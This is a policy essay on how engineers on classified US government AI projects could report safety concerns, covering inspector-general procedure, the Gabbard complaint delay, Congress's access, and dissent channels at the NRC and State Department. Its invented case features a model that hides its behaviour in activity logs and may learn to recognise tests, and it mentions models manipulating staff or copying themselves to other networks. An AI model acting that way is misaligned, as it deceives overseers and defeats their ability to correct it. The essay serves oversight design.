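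Congress has the most freedom with bodies of its own. Roberts wrote that it may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", provided they exercise no executive power. GAO is the main existing example. The President appoints its head to a 15-year term from candidates suggested by a commission of congressional leaders. Because only Congress can remove the head, the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that the head may not exercise executive power.

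These two rulings make it hard for one office to pass all four tests. The President must probably be able to dismiss any official who can order a government AI project to stop, so an official whom the President cannot dismiss can probably investigate and inform others but not give that order.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A complaint can also stall without anyone being dismissed. According to a letter from Fox that Whistleblower Aid quoted, the May 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, alleged that somebody had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes". It also alleged that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department.

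Tamara Johnson, then the inspector general, did not find either allegation credible. This put the complaint on the slower route, which requires an employee to wait for security instructions from the Director, in this case the person accused, before approaching the intelligence committees.

Gabbard approved the complaint's release to Congress on 30 January 2026, 238 days after Johnson's office first asked for the instructions. The time allowed for forwarding a credible complaint is seven days.

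Officials then delivered it by hand to the "Gang of Eight". Straight Arrow News' *Secret complaint and disputed timeline drive concerns about DNI Tulsi Gabbard* describes this group as the party leaders in each chamber and the most senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. The lawmakers could not take notes, according to the Washington Examiner.

Fox blamed the delay partly on classification problems and a government shutdown. He wrote that the intelligence report behind the complaint was the "most sensitive to date" in any urgent-concern case his office had received. Officials would ordinarily describe such a report to the Gang of Eight only orally, according to KRDO.

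Gabbard said she learned of the complaint only in late 2025. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), Fox's letter says she claimed that her acting general counsel, Charles Newman, "had never informed" her that she needed to provide instructions. She also denied hiding the complaint in a safe. In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she said she had never possessed it and had first seen it about two weeks earlier, when she reviewed how to share it.

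The complainant's lawyers accepted that intelligence this secret is difficult to handle, but argued that it could be done and should not have taken nearly eight months. Senator Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told CNN that "somebody's not telling the truth". PBS reported that Republicans rejected the complaint and Democrats questioned the delay.

Gabbard also stressed, correctly, that neither inspector general had found the complaint credible. However, Johnson had been unable to assess the second allegation.

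The public evidence does not show whether Gabbard delayed the complaint deliberately. If her account is true, the procedure let the complaint wait for months without any decision from her, because a lawyer did not pass on a message. The law should not let a complaint wait indefinitely for a reply from the accused official's staff, whatever their motives.

The procedure did eventually let lawmakers read a complaint that neither inspector general had found credible. Federal law allows this, as Newsday noted. But the lawmakers did not get the underlying intelligence report. On 24 February, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, asked for that report unless there was a valid claim of privilege. They also asked for instructions that would let the complainant meet the committees, according to Warner's office.

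### The intelligence director as head of AI policy

Jay Clayton replaced Gabbard on 3 August 2026. On 4 October Trump announced that Clayton would also lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence is "super intelligence"). Its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Trump also named the Pentagon's Emil Michael and the heads of the FTC and the government's personnel office as members.

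The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* (2026). It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the job also gives the intelligence chief a leading part in domestic technology and economic policy.

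Clayton told CNBC in September that no American should consider a pause in AI development a good strategy, because other countries would continue. He also told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). These views are common in the administration, and they don't show that he would mishandle a complaint. But his new job is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and a complaint about a classified model could slow that work.

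As Director, Clayton also supervises the IC IG and can forbid an inquiry. If the engineer's complaint went to the IC IG, Clayton would receive it before any lawmaker did.

The appointment also weakens a safeguard for other agencies. When the head of an agency such as the NSA has a conflict of interest over a complaint, the Director is supposed to be the more neutral reader, but the Director now has a conflict too if the complaint is about AI.

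How serious this conflict is depends on the complaint. The public descriptions give the Force a coordinating role and do not put Clayton in charge of any particular model or programme. He might therefore have no reason to protect the engineer's programme manager, and could use his position to have every intelligence agency check for the same fault. He also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, while it ran a reward programme for whistleblowers. The conflict would be more serious if an employee reported that agencies were adopting AI models faster than they could test them, since that would be a criticism of the policy he leads.

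Clayton could reduce the problem without a new law. He could issue standing security instructions that any complainant may follow, so nobody has to ask his lawyers for permission. He could also promise to forward AI complaints on the day he receives them and send his comments later. A future Director could withdraw either measure, so Congress would need to make them permanent.

### What Congress can read and do

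The intelligence committees are the most independent of the existing recipients, because the President cannot dismiss a member of Congress. But which members may read about a secret AI project depends on how the executive branch has organised it.

The intelligence committees oversee intelligence programmes. In extraordinary circumstances, the President can notify only the Gang of Eight of covert actions, which are operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The Pentagon reports special access programmes, its most tightly restricted projects, to the armed services and appropriations committees. For the most sensitive of these, the Secretary of Defense can limit the information to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. An engineer on one of these military programmes could contact the intelligence committees and find that nobody there has access to the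 programme.

Committee staff need clearances and access to each compartment, and officials often exclude them from the most restricted briefings, leaving lawmakers to judge technical material alone. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult his staff, and so felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. Rockefeller put a copy of the letter in a safe, and the programme continued. A lawmaker who read the engineer's complaint under the same restrictions could not ask an expert whether the logs showed deception or a fault.

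Committees with proper access can put pressure on a project by holding closed hearings, subpoenaing records, writing conditions into the secret parts of budget bills and asking the Senate to delay nominations. They can also change the law. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community says lawmakers added several AI clauses to the 2026 intelligence authorisation law after the office discussed ODNI's adoption of AI with Congress. But this takes months, and the committees can't order an agency to switch off a model.

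Lawmakers can make a secret public in some circumstances. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. This protection allowed Senator Mike Gravel to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in a subcommittee meeting in 1971. Each chamber also has a procedure for releasing classified information over the President's objection. These are last resorts, because publishing the details of the engineer's model might help an adversary exploit it, and a member's own chamber could punish an unauthorised disclosure.

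The committees' independence also depends on who controls them. A subpoena usually needs the support of the majority, and members of the President's party may be reluctant to embarrass him. The two parties' reactions to the Gabbard complaint fit this pattern, although Republicans may have found the complaint weak. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which should make it easier to investigate the current administration's projects. But a channel that works only when different parties control Congress and the White House would still be unreliable.

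GAO could supply some of the technical help that lawmakers lack. It has cleared staff and has audited secret military programmes, and its head does not depend on the President. Its weakness is that, although it can normally sue an agency that withholds records, it cannot sue for records of activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. For an NSA project, it would depend on the agency's cooperation or pressure from the committees.

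### The dispute over who controls secrets

Presidents of both parties have claimed a constitutional right to control which secrets reach Congress. The claim rests mainly on the President's role as commander-in-chief, and its supporters cite *Egan*, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision on security clearances. When President Bill Clinton signed the urgent-concern law in 1998, he said it did not limit his authority to control the disclosure of certain classified information to Congress.

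Congress answered in the same law, finding that it has its own need to know about alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch, including the intelligence agencies. Lawmakers also point out that they need information to declare war and to fund and oversee secret programmes. A 1912 law protects federal employees' right to give information to Congress, though it does not mention classified material. The Supreme Court has not settled the dispute. A 1989 case about secrecy agreements involved the question, but the Court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding it.

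*Slaughter* does not settle the question either, because it concerns dismissal. But it helps the executive branch argue that if voters are to hold one President responsible for secret programmes, the President must be able to control the people who run them and the information they release.

There are also practical reasons for executive control. Every additional reader is another possible source of a leak. Officials who run a programme may know that a harmless-looking detail would expose a spy or an ally's secret, while an inspector general might not. Officials can withdraw a clearance from an employee who mishandles secrets, but they cannot remove a careless lawmaker from office. An agency head who reads a complaint first can correct an obvious mistake before it starts a political dispute.

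These are good reasons for letting the executive branch decide how a report is sent and which details need extra protection, but much weaker reasons for letting it decide whether the report is sent at all. The official who knows most about a programme's secrets may also have the most to lose from a complaint about it. The executive branch already trusts a few members of Congress with its most sensitive operations, so sending the engineer's complaint to two of them would add little risk of a leak.

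### The Szilard petition

In July 1945 a group of cleared scientists tried to warn President Harry Truman through a channel that their project's leaders controlled. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the atomic bomb against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed the final version, dated 17 July.

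The scientists who signed Leo Szilard's petition to President Truman could not publish it, because the bomb was secret. Szilard gave the petition to Arthur Compton, who directed their laboratory's work, and Compton passed it to the Army officers in charge of the project on 24 July 1945. The next day the Army issued the order to use the bomb. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had the petition delivered to the Secretary of War's office on 1 August. Truman was abroad and apparently never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

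The channel failed the delivery test even though nobody in it openly refused to forward the petition. Groves wanted to use the bomb, and he could keep the petition from arriving in time just by delaying it. Compton also had a conflict of interest, since he belonged to a scientific panel that had advised in June that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, but he did pass the petition on.

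Earlier delivery might have changed nothing, because senior officials had already considered and rejected proposals to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. The scientists were also disputing a policy. A delay could do more damage in the engineer's case, because the engineer has found a fact that the decision-makers don't know and that might change their decision.

### Delivery to two branches

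Congress could prevent this kind of delay by requiring the inspector general to send a credible complaint to the agency head and the intelligence committees on the same day. The agency head could still comment and propose extra security measures, but the committees would no longer have to wait for that response before receiving the complaint.

Congress has used a similar rule for less sensitive documents. According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, a requirement added in February 2026 makes the Director send the IC IG's semiannual report to the defence appropriations subcommittees at the same time as to the intelligence committees. The report still goes first to the Director, who has 30 days to send it on. A rule for simultaneous delivery of complaints would have to drop the step of sending them to the Director first.

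The table compares this remedy with four others.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What project leadership could still do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous delivery | Agency head cannot hold a complaint | Withhold the evidence behind it | President may claim a right to review it first |
| Deadline for security instructions, after which standing rules apply | Silence cannot block a complainant | Write very restrictive instructions | Standing rules may not suit an unusual secret |
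| Substitute for a conflicted official | Accused official does not handle the complaint | Influence the substitute | Every substitute may answer to the same superior |
| Cleared AI testers at GAO | Lawmakers get independent technical advice | Refuse access to intelligence records | Creates another store of secrets |
| Board with binding authority | Someone other than project leadership must approve major steps | Give the board incomplete briefings | President may claim that it limits military command |

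A deadline is the easiest option to defend. Under a seven-day deadline, the Gabbard complainant could have followed standing instructions if the Director had not replied in time, such as meeting two named committee members in a secure room. The President would still control the method of disclosure, which is where the executive branch has its strongest claim. Simultaneous delivery would be faster but would invite a constitutional challenge, so Congress should include the deadline as a fallback in case a court strikes down simultaneous delivery.

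A substitute works only if it comes from outside the chain of command that caused the conflict. If an AI complaint is against the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense would be a poor substitute because his department also uses the models. The inspector general could instead send the complaint straight to the committees.

### A board that can forbid the next step

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would be the only recipient in the comparison with power over the project. After *Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss its members at will. But Congress can still write rules for how a board makes decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress could require Senate consent for appointments, a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority for a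 decision.

These rules could partly replace protection from dismissal if a project needed the board's approval to go ahead. Suppose the board has five members and four must approve any expansion of a model's use. Two members read the engineer's evidence and object. If the President dismisses both, the three remaining members cannot approve the expansion until the Senate confirms at least one replacement, so the dismissals would delay the project.

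The rule would have the opposite effect if the project could continue until four members voted to stop it. The President could then prevent a pause by dismissing two members. The law would also have to bar temporary appointments, or the President could fill the empty seats without the Senate.

The Congressional Research Service warned that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. An empty board could hold up a harmless project, or an urgent one in wartime. Congress could limit this risk by requiring approval only for major steps, such as connecting a model to a weapons network. The President might still argue that Congress cannot give a board a veto over military operations, and no court has ruled on such a board for AI.

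A board would also need its own source of information. If the programme manager wrote its briefings, the board could approve the engineer's model without learning that the model hides its behaviour. The law should therefore require the inspector general to send the board any credible safety complaint before it votes, and should give the board's technical staff access to the logs.

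## Getting a decision in time and checking that the channel works

A report can reach an independent reader and still change nothing, because the reader may lack the time or technical knowledge to follow it up, or may hope that somebody else will. The State Department's first rules for dissenting diplomats, from November 1971, had this weakness. The chair of an employee forum objected that they did not require the department to act on a dissent, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State Department Dissent Channel*. The department named a responsible office the following April.

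Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from channels that must resolve it. She recommends the second kind for AI projects, because the most important disputes will probably be technical.

### Duties to respond

Suppose the engineer in the invented case reports on Monday 1 March 2027, and the senior officials will decide on Friday 26 March whether to expand the model's use. Congress could impose five duties, and the deadlines suggested here would produce an answer before then.

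1. Acknowledgement. Within two working days, by 3 March, the recipient confirms that a named person has the report. If the engineer hears nothing, there is still time to try another lawful recipient.
2. Technical review. People from outside the programme test the claim and give a first finding within ten working days, by 15 March. They need computing power as well as skill. At two minutes a run, the 30,000 runs needed to catch a one-in-10,000 overstep would take six weeks on one copy of the model and about two days on 20 copies.
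3. A written answer. By 22 March the recipient tells the engineer which claims the tests supported, what is still uncertain and what the project will do. The engineer can read a classified answer in a secure room. A written answer also makes errors easier to spot, for example if the reviewers tested the wrong version of the model.
4. Escalation. If no answer comes, the report goes automatically to the intelligence committees on 23 March, without anyone's permission.
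5. A temporary halt. If the claim is grave and plausible, the project postpones the disputed step until the review ends.

Deadlines can encourage hasty rejections, because rejecting a report is the quickest way to close it. The recipient should therefore be allowed to answer "we don't know yet", as long as the halt continues in the meantime.

### The engineer's case on a calendar

None of the three proposals includes all five duties. The table applies their deadlines to the engineer's case and adds an emergency route modelled on CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence. The table assumes that the engineer confirms the urgent concern on the day of filing, the inspector general finds it credible, and every official uses all the time allowed.

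| Step | Inspector general (IC IG) | AI safety institute (CAISI) | Senate bill | CRITIC-style route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report arrives | 1 March | No deadline, since officials must first grant access | 1 March, if the engineer picks a lawful recipient | 1 March, within about an hour |
| Recipient judges it | 15 March | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
| Engineer learns the result | 18 March | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
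| Intelligence committees have it | 22 March | No deadline | No deadline, unless they are the first recipient | Only if they are on the delivery list |
| Somebody tests the model | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
| Somebody decides what to do | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |

Under the urgent-concern procedure, lawmakers would receive the complaint four days before the officials' decision, perhaps without test results. If the inspector general did not find the complaint credible, the 22 March date would no longer apply. CAISI could receive a report sooner under Representative Moran's incident-reporting bill, but only from the company. If the company learned of a qualifying incident on 1 March, it would have to notify the Commerce Department by 8 March, and Congress would hear of the most serious incidents by 10 March.

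The Senate bill's deadlines begin only after a reprisal. If the company dismissed the engineer on 1 April, the engineer would probably have until 30 June to complain to the Labor Department. If the engineer complained on 15 April and the department had not made a final decision by 12 October, the engineer could then go to court. By then the agency could have been using the expanded model for more than six months.

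### What an emergency route could add

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling an emergency route on CRITIC, which carries intelligence that may need the President's immediate attention. She reports that CRITIC cut delivery to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. Her figures come from Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, but Tidwell measured the average time from a reporter in the field to intelligence users in Washington. That average fell to about an hour and a half in the first few months after the system started in July 1958, and to an hour or less by the end of the first year. Tidwell gave no average for the last step to the White House, which came after headquarters had had a chance to evaluate the message.

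The improvement was still large. In 1953 even the most critical information took at least five or six hours to be delivered after interception, according to NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President*. Tidwell attributed the improvement to better equipment and handling. When a reporter marked a message CRITIC, it went to all the main intelligence agencies at once. Some reporters slowed delivery by adding recipients of their own. One addressed a message to General Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the intended readers had to wait until somebody woke him and he authorised its release.

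An AI project could adopt the fixed delivery list, which would also prevent a programme manager from leaving out recipients they would rather not inform. It could also adopt the rule in ODNI's *Critical Information (CRITIC)* that staff should send the message even if they are unsure whether it meets the threshold or lack confirmation.

The engineer could not use the present system. ODNI lets any US government official in the intelligence community start a CRITIC message, but company staff cannot. ODNI's examples do not include hidden model behaviour, though a cyber incident that affected military command and control might qualify. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting contractors send messages and having the NSA deliver them to the President and the relevant project teams at the same time. Since the NSA uses advanced models itself, the list of recipients should include somebody outside the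 agency.

Even with those changes, a CRITIC-style route would deliver a warning without requiring anyone to answer it. It would be best for dangers that may develop within hours, such as a model copying itself to another network. The engineer's finding can wait two weeks for a proper test. If reports like it regularly woke senior officials at night, those officials would soon stop paying attention.

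### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, has a detailed procedure for resolving technical disputes. Staff who disagree with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". The rules in NRC (2023) set a goal of 135 business days, or about six months:

- 10 days to screen the filing
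- 10 days to try for an informal settlement
- 10 days to appoint a panel, normally of three people
- 75 days for the panel's report
- 30 days for the decision

The employee can suggest panel members, and the panel normally includes one of them. Before the detailed review, the panel tries to agree on a short summary of the issues with the employee, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a question the employee didn't ask. Under the rules, the panel must disregard the employee's possible motives. If a filing appears to involve an immediate danger to the public, senior officials can act on it without waiting for the panel.

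The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision. Employees can appeal, but contractors cannot, and the goal is to decide appeals within another 77 business days.

According to NRC records, an employee filed a case on 6 October 2008 about how the agency planned to close a long-running safety issue. The panel reported on 19 March 2009 and the decision came on 27 May, more than seven months after the filing.

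A review can finish too late to affect the decision it concerns. After one of a Palo Verde reactor's two emergency generators exploded, the owner asked to keep the reactor running for up to 62 days without that generator. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that NRC staff filed differing opinions against the agency's approval. Under the 2023 goals, a panel's report would be due long after the 62 days had passed.

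In March 2026 the NRC cut its goal for resolving a dispute from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It now ranks disputes by their importance to safety, and reviewers do no other work until they finish. Executive director Mike King said the agency had been slow and that many of the disputes had little to do with safety. The NRC tested the new approach on two objections to draft decisions, which go through a related procedure. They took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 before. Two cases are too few to show that the new goals are realistic, and faster decisions aren't necessarily correct.

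Under the new goals, the engineer would get a decision between 16 and 30 March, so a slow case would still miss the officials' meeting on 26 March. Somebody outside the programme should do the ranking, because anyone who wanted a quick, shallow review could rate the finding as minor.

A classified AI project could copy the agreed summary, the employee's say in choosing the panel and the use of full-time reviewers. Other parts of the procedure would cause problems:

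- The NRC normally expects staff to discuss a disagreement with their managers first. This would alert the programme manager, although the rules make exceptions for extenuating circumstances.
- The NRC can find reviewers across the agency and at national laboratories, while a compartment may contain only a dozen people.
- An employee can ask the NRC to publish the file after a case closes, so outsiders can sometimes check the reasoning. A secret project would need a cleared auditor to do this.
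- Many of the engineers on an AI project would be contractors, who need the same right of appeal as government staff.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The Dissent Channel lets diplomats send disagreements about foreign policy to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff. Supervisors cannot stop or alter a message, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). The planning staff have two working days to acknowledge it and 30 to 60 working days to give a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). For the engineer, the acknowledgement would arrive by 3 March, but the reply would come between 12 April and 24 May, well after the officials' decision.

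Diplomats send about five to ten messages a year through the State Department's Dissent Channel, according to *Blinken's Breach of Faith*, an opinion article in The American Conservative. Nobody has measured the messages' effect properly, because the department keeps them confidential. The Foreign Service Journal wrote that some of the hundreds sent over the decades had led to policy changes. The Congressional Research Service concluded from the few public messages that dissent messages may rarely affect policy.

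In March 2025, ten officers sent a message objecting to the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. The message prompted congressional inquiries and closer scrutiny, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), whose publisher, the diplomats' association, gave the officers an award. The administration still closed the agency, so whether the message succeeded depends on the measure. It failed if success means changing the decision, but it would count as a success if the measure is a timely reply and the department answered on time. A better measure for an AI channel is whether someone competent tested the claim before the decision.

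The ban on altering messages and the two-day acknowledgement would work well on a classified project. The duty to reply would not be enough, because somebody has to run the model to answer the engineer's concern, while the planning staff can answer a policy argument without testing anything.

The department has also tried to keep the messages from Congress, arguing that wider circulation would discourage diplomats from writing frankly. In 2023 Representative Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, threatened to hold the Secretary of State in contempt before his panel could see a July 2021 message about the withdrawal from Afghanistan. That concern about frankness is reasonable where staff have been promised confidentiality, so an AI channel should tell staff at the start that unanswered reports go to Congress.

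### How long reprisal cases take

Colleagues will judge the channel partly by what happens to the first person who uses it, and they may have to wait years to find out. Lieutenant Commander Shannon Bencs, then the fuels director at Pearl Harbor, reported problems at the Navy's Red Hill fuel store, which leaked in 2021 and contaminated drinking water for tens of thousands of people. She lost her post in May 2021 and complained that her commanders had retaliated against her.

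Bencs waited nearly four years for the Pentagon inspector general's preliminary report, which arrived in February 2025, according to The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military. The report found that her commanding officer had a motive to retaliate, but concluded that the actions against her either had not harmed her career or were based on her job performance. She disputed this and planned to submit witness statements. Even if the inspector general was right, a wait of nearly four years does little to reassure a colleague who is deciding whether to report something now.

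The Boeing whistleblower John Barnett waited almost as long as she did for the Labor Department to handle his complaint, but two cases do not establish a typical wait.

Ryan Sweazey, a former Air Force inspector general who runs a campaign group, told The War Horse that investigators substantiate only 2.4% of reprisal complaints. He cited a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service. The low figure could reflect weak complaints, poor investigations or both. His group wants mandatory timelines for investigations. A deadline alone might lead investigators to close difficult cases as unsubstantiated, so a better rule would protect the complainant when an investigation runs late. For example, if an investigation into the engineer's treatment took more than 90 days, the engineer could keep full pay until it ended.

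### Who can call a halt

The consequences of a halt depend on what is halted. Postponing the expansion of the engineer's model would do little harm, because the agency could keep using the model as before. Stopping a training run wastes expensive computing time. Switching off a model that soldiers rely on to detect incoming drones could get people killed.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately by going through one duty officer. The officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, whoever requested the halt would have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams. A credible threat would go to the board and a senior official a few hours later. Longer halts would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final decision.

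Other industries give junior staff similar powers. Toyota lets anyone on a production line pull a cord that stops it, and many construction firms let workers stop dangerous work. The law gives workers a much narrower right. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld their right to refuse tasks they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this covers only a person's own work and does not let them stop a whole project.

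Staff should be able to start a short halt to a training run easily, but extending it should require evidence. This limits the time lost to false alarms. Suppose a project has 200 technical staff, and each wrongly stops a training run once every five years. That makes 40 false alarms a year. The project would lose less than 0.5% of the year if each halt lasted an hour, but about a third of it if each lasted three days.

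A spy or an angry employee could also use halts for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this risk because senior approval would limit how long each halt lasts. She describes a safer alternative in which staff request a halt and the compliance or risk team decides quickly, though this could be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes. A project could require anyone who has called two halts without good evidence to get a second person's agreement before calling another. It should punish only people who knowingly raise false alarms, because otherwise honest staff will hesitate.

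The rules should depend on what stops:

| Type of halt | Who can start it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run or test | Any member of the technical staff | The risk team at first, then the board |
| Expansion of a model's use | The inspector general or other recipient | A reviewer outside the programme |
| Model already in operational use | The commander, who must answer a request in writing | The commander, after a technical review |

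Under these rules, the inspector general would request the halt, so the engineer's name would not appear on it. On a Toyota line everyone can see who pulled the cord, and that visibility would be a serious drawback in a compartment with 12 members. Congress would have to give the inspector general this power, and having it would probably make the office more vulnerable to a challenge under *Trump v. Slaughter*.

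The person who ends a halt needs to check the repair carefully. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch bad behaviour can reinforce it. If developers trained the engineer's model until its activity reports looked accurate in tests, the model might just get better at recognising tests. Before allowing the expansion, reviewers should repeat the original comparison with new tasks that look like ordinary work.

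### Checks an overseer can run

The intelligence committees, or cleared auditors working for them, could check the channel once a year without reading every complaint.

Test complaints are the most direct way to check the channel. An auditor sends realistic reports with made-up logs, hiding a fault in some of them, and records who opens each report, how long each step takes and whether the reviewers find the fault. CRITIC's operators have long used test messages, and the State Department runs exercises that aim for delivery in under ten minutes. The auditor can also ask a security specialist to use the access records to guess who wrote a report. Test complaints should not accuse a real person, and the auditor should stop the exercise if a genuine emergency needs the same reviewers.

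Tests are particularly useful because there may be very few real reports, as with the IC IG's seven urgent-concern complaints in six months. An office that normally answers only 65% of reports on time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect record on seven.

The auditor should measure the time to each step from the reporter's first contact, because starting the count at a later formality can leave out months of waiting. Publishing the median and the age of the oldest open case is more useful than publishing an average, which can mislead. If nine reports take five days each and the tenth takes 200, the average is about 25 days, although none of them took close to that long.

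When an office calculates the share of reports answered, it should count an answer only if it addresses each technical claim in the report. Otherwise, the office could reach 100% by sending everyone the same letter. A cleared specialist could read a random sample of answers and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

Confidential surveys can reach people who never report anything. In December 1989 the NRC appointed a panel to review its dissent procedures. The panel surveyed employees and interviewed managers and people who had filed dissents. For an AI project, the most useful questions are whether staff saw something dangerous in the past year, whether they reported it and, if not, why. Staff can answer these questions without giving classified details. The auditor should combine the results from several compartments, since one worried answer from a team of 12 could prompt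 a search for the person who gave it.

A survey with few replies is easy to dismiss. In 2026 the diplomats' association sent a survey to 6,400 members, and 97% of the 1,061 who replied reported lower morale. A State Department spokeswoman called it "very clearly skewed", according to The Straits Times' *US diplomats warn Trump’s policies straining ties with allies*. The survey shows that about 1,000 diplomats, or 16% of those invited, reported lower morale, but it can't show how common the problem was among those who didn't reply. An AI project could get more replies by giving staff time to complete the survey at work and having an outside body collect the answers.

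Several patterns should worry an overseer:

- Most reports come from people who have already left.
- Staff go to lawyers or Congress before they try the channel.
- Reporters often withdraw after their first conversation with the office.
- Staff cannot name the office that takes classified complaints.
- One compartment produces no reports, while others using the same model produce several.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation, and so can a low number of reports. Suppose two projects each have 100 staff and two reports a year. In the first, two people saw something dangerous and both reported it, while in the second, 20 people did and 18 kept quiet. A survey could distinguish the two projects if staff answered honestly. A rise in reports can be good news because it may mean that fewer people are keeping quiet, especially just after training on how to use the channel.

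An auditor who doubts the survey can plant a harmless fault in test logs and see whether anyone reports it. If ten engineers open the logs and none reports the fault, the auditor can ask them confidentially whether they noticed it. Engineers who missed it need better tools or training. If several noticed it and said nothing, the project has a problem with its channel, even if it receives few complaints.
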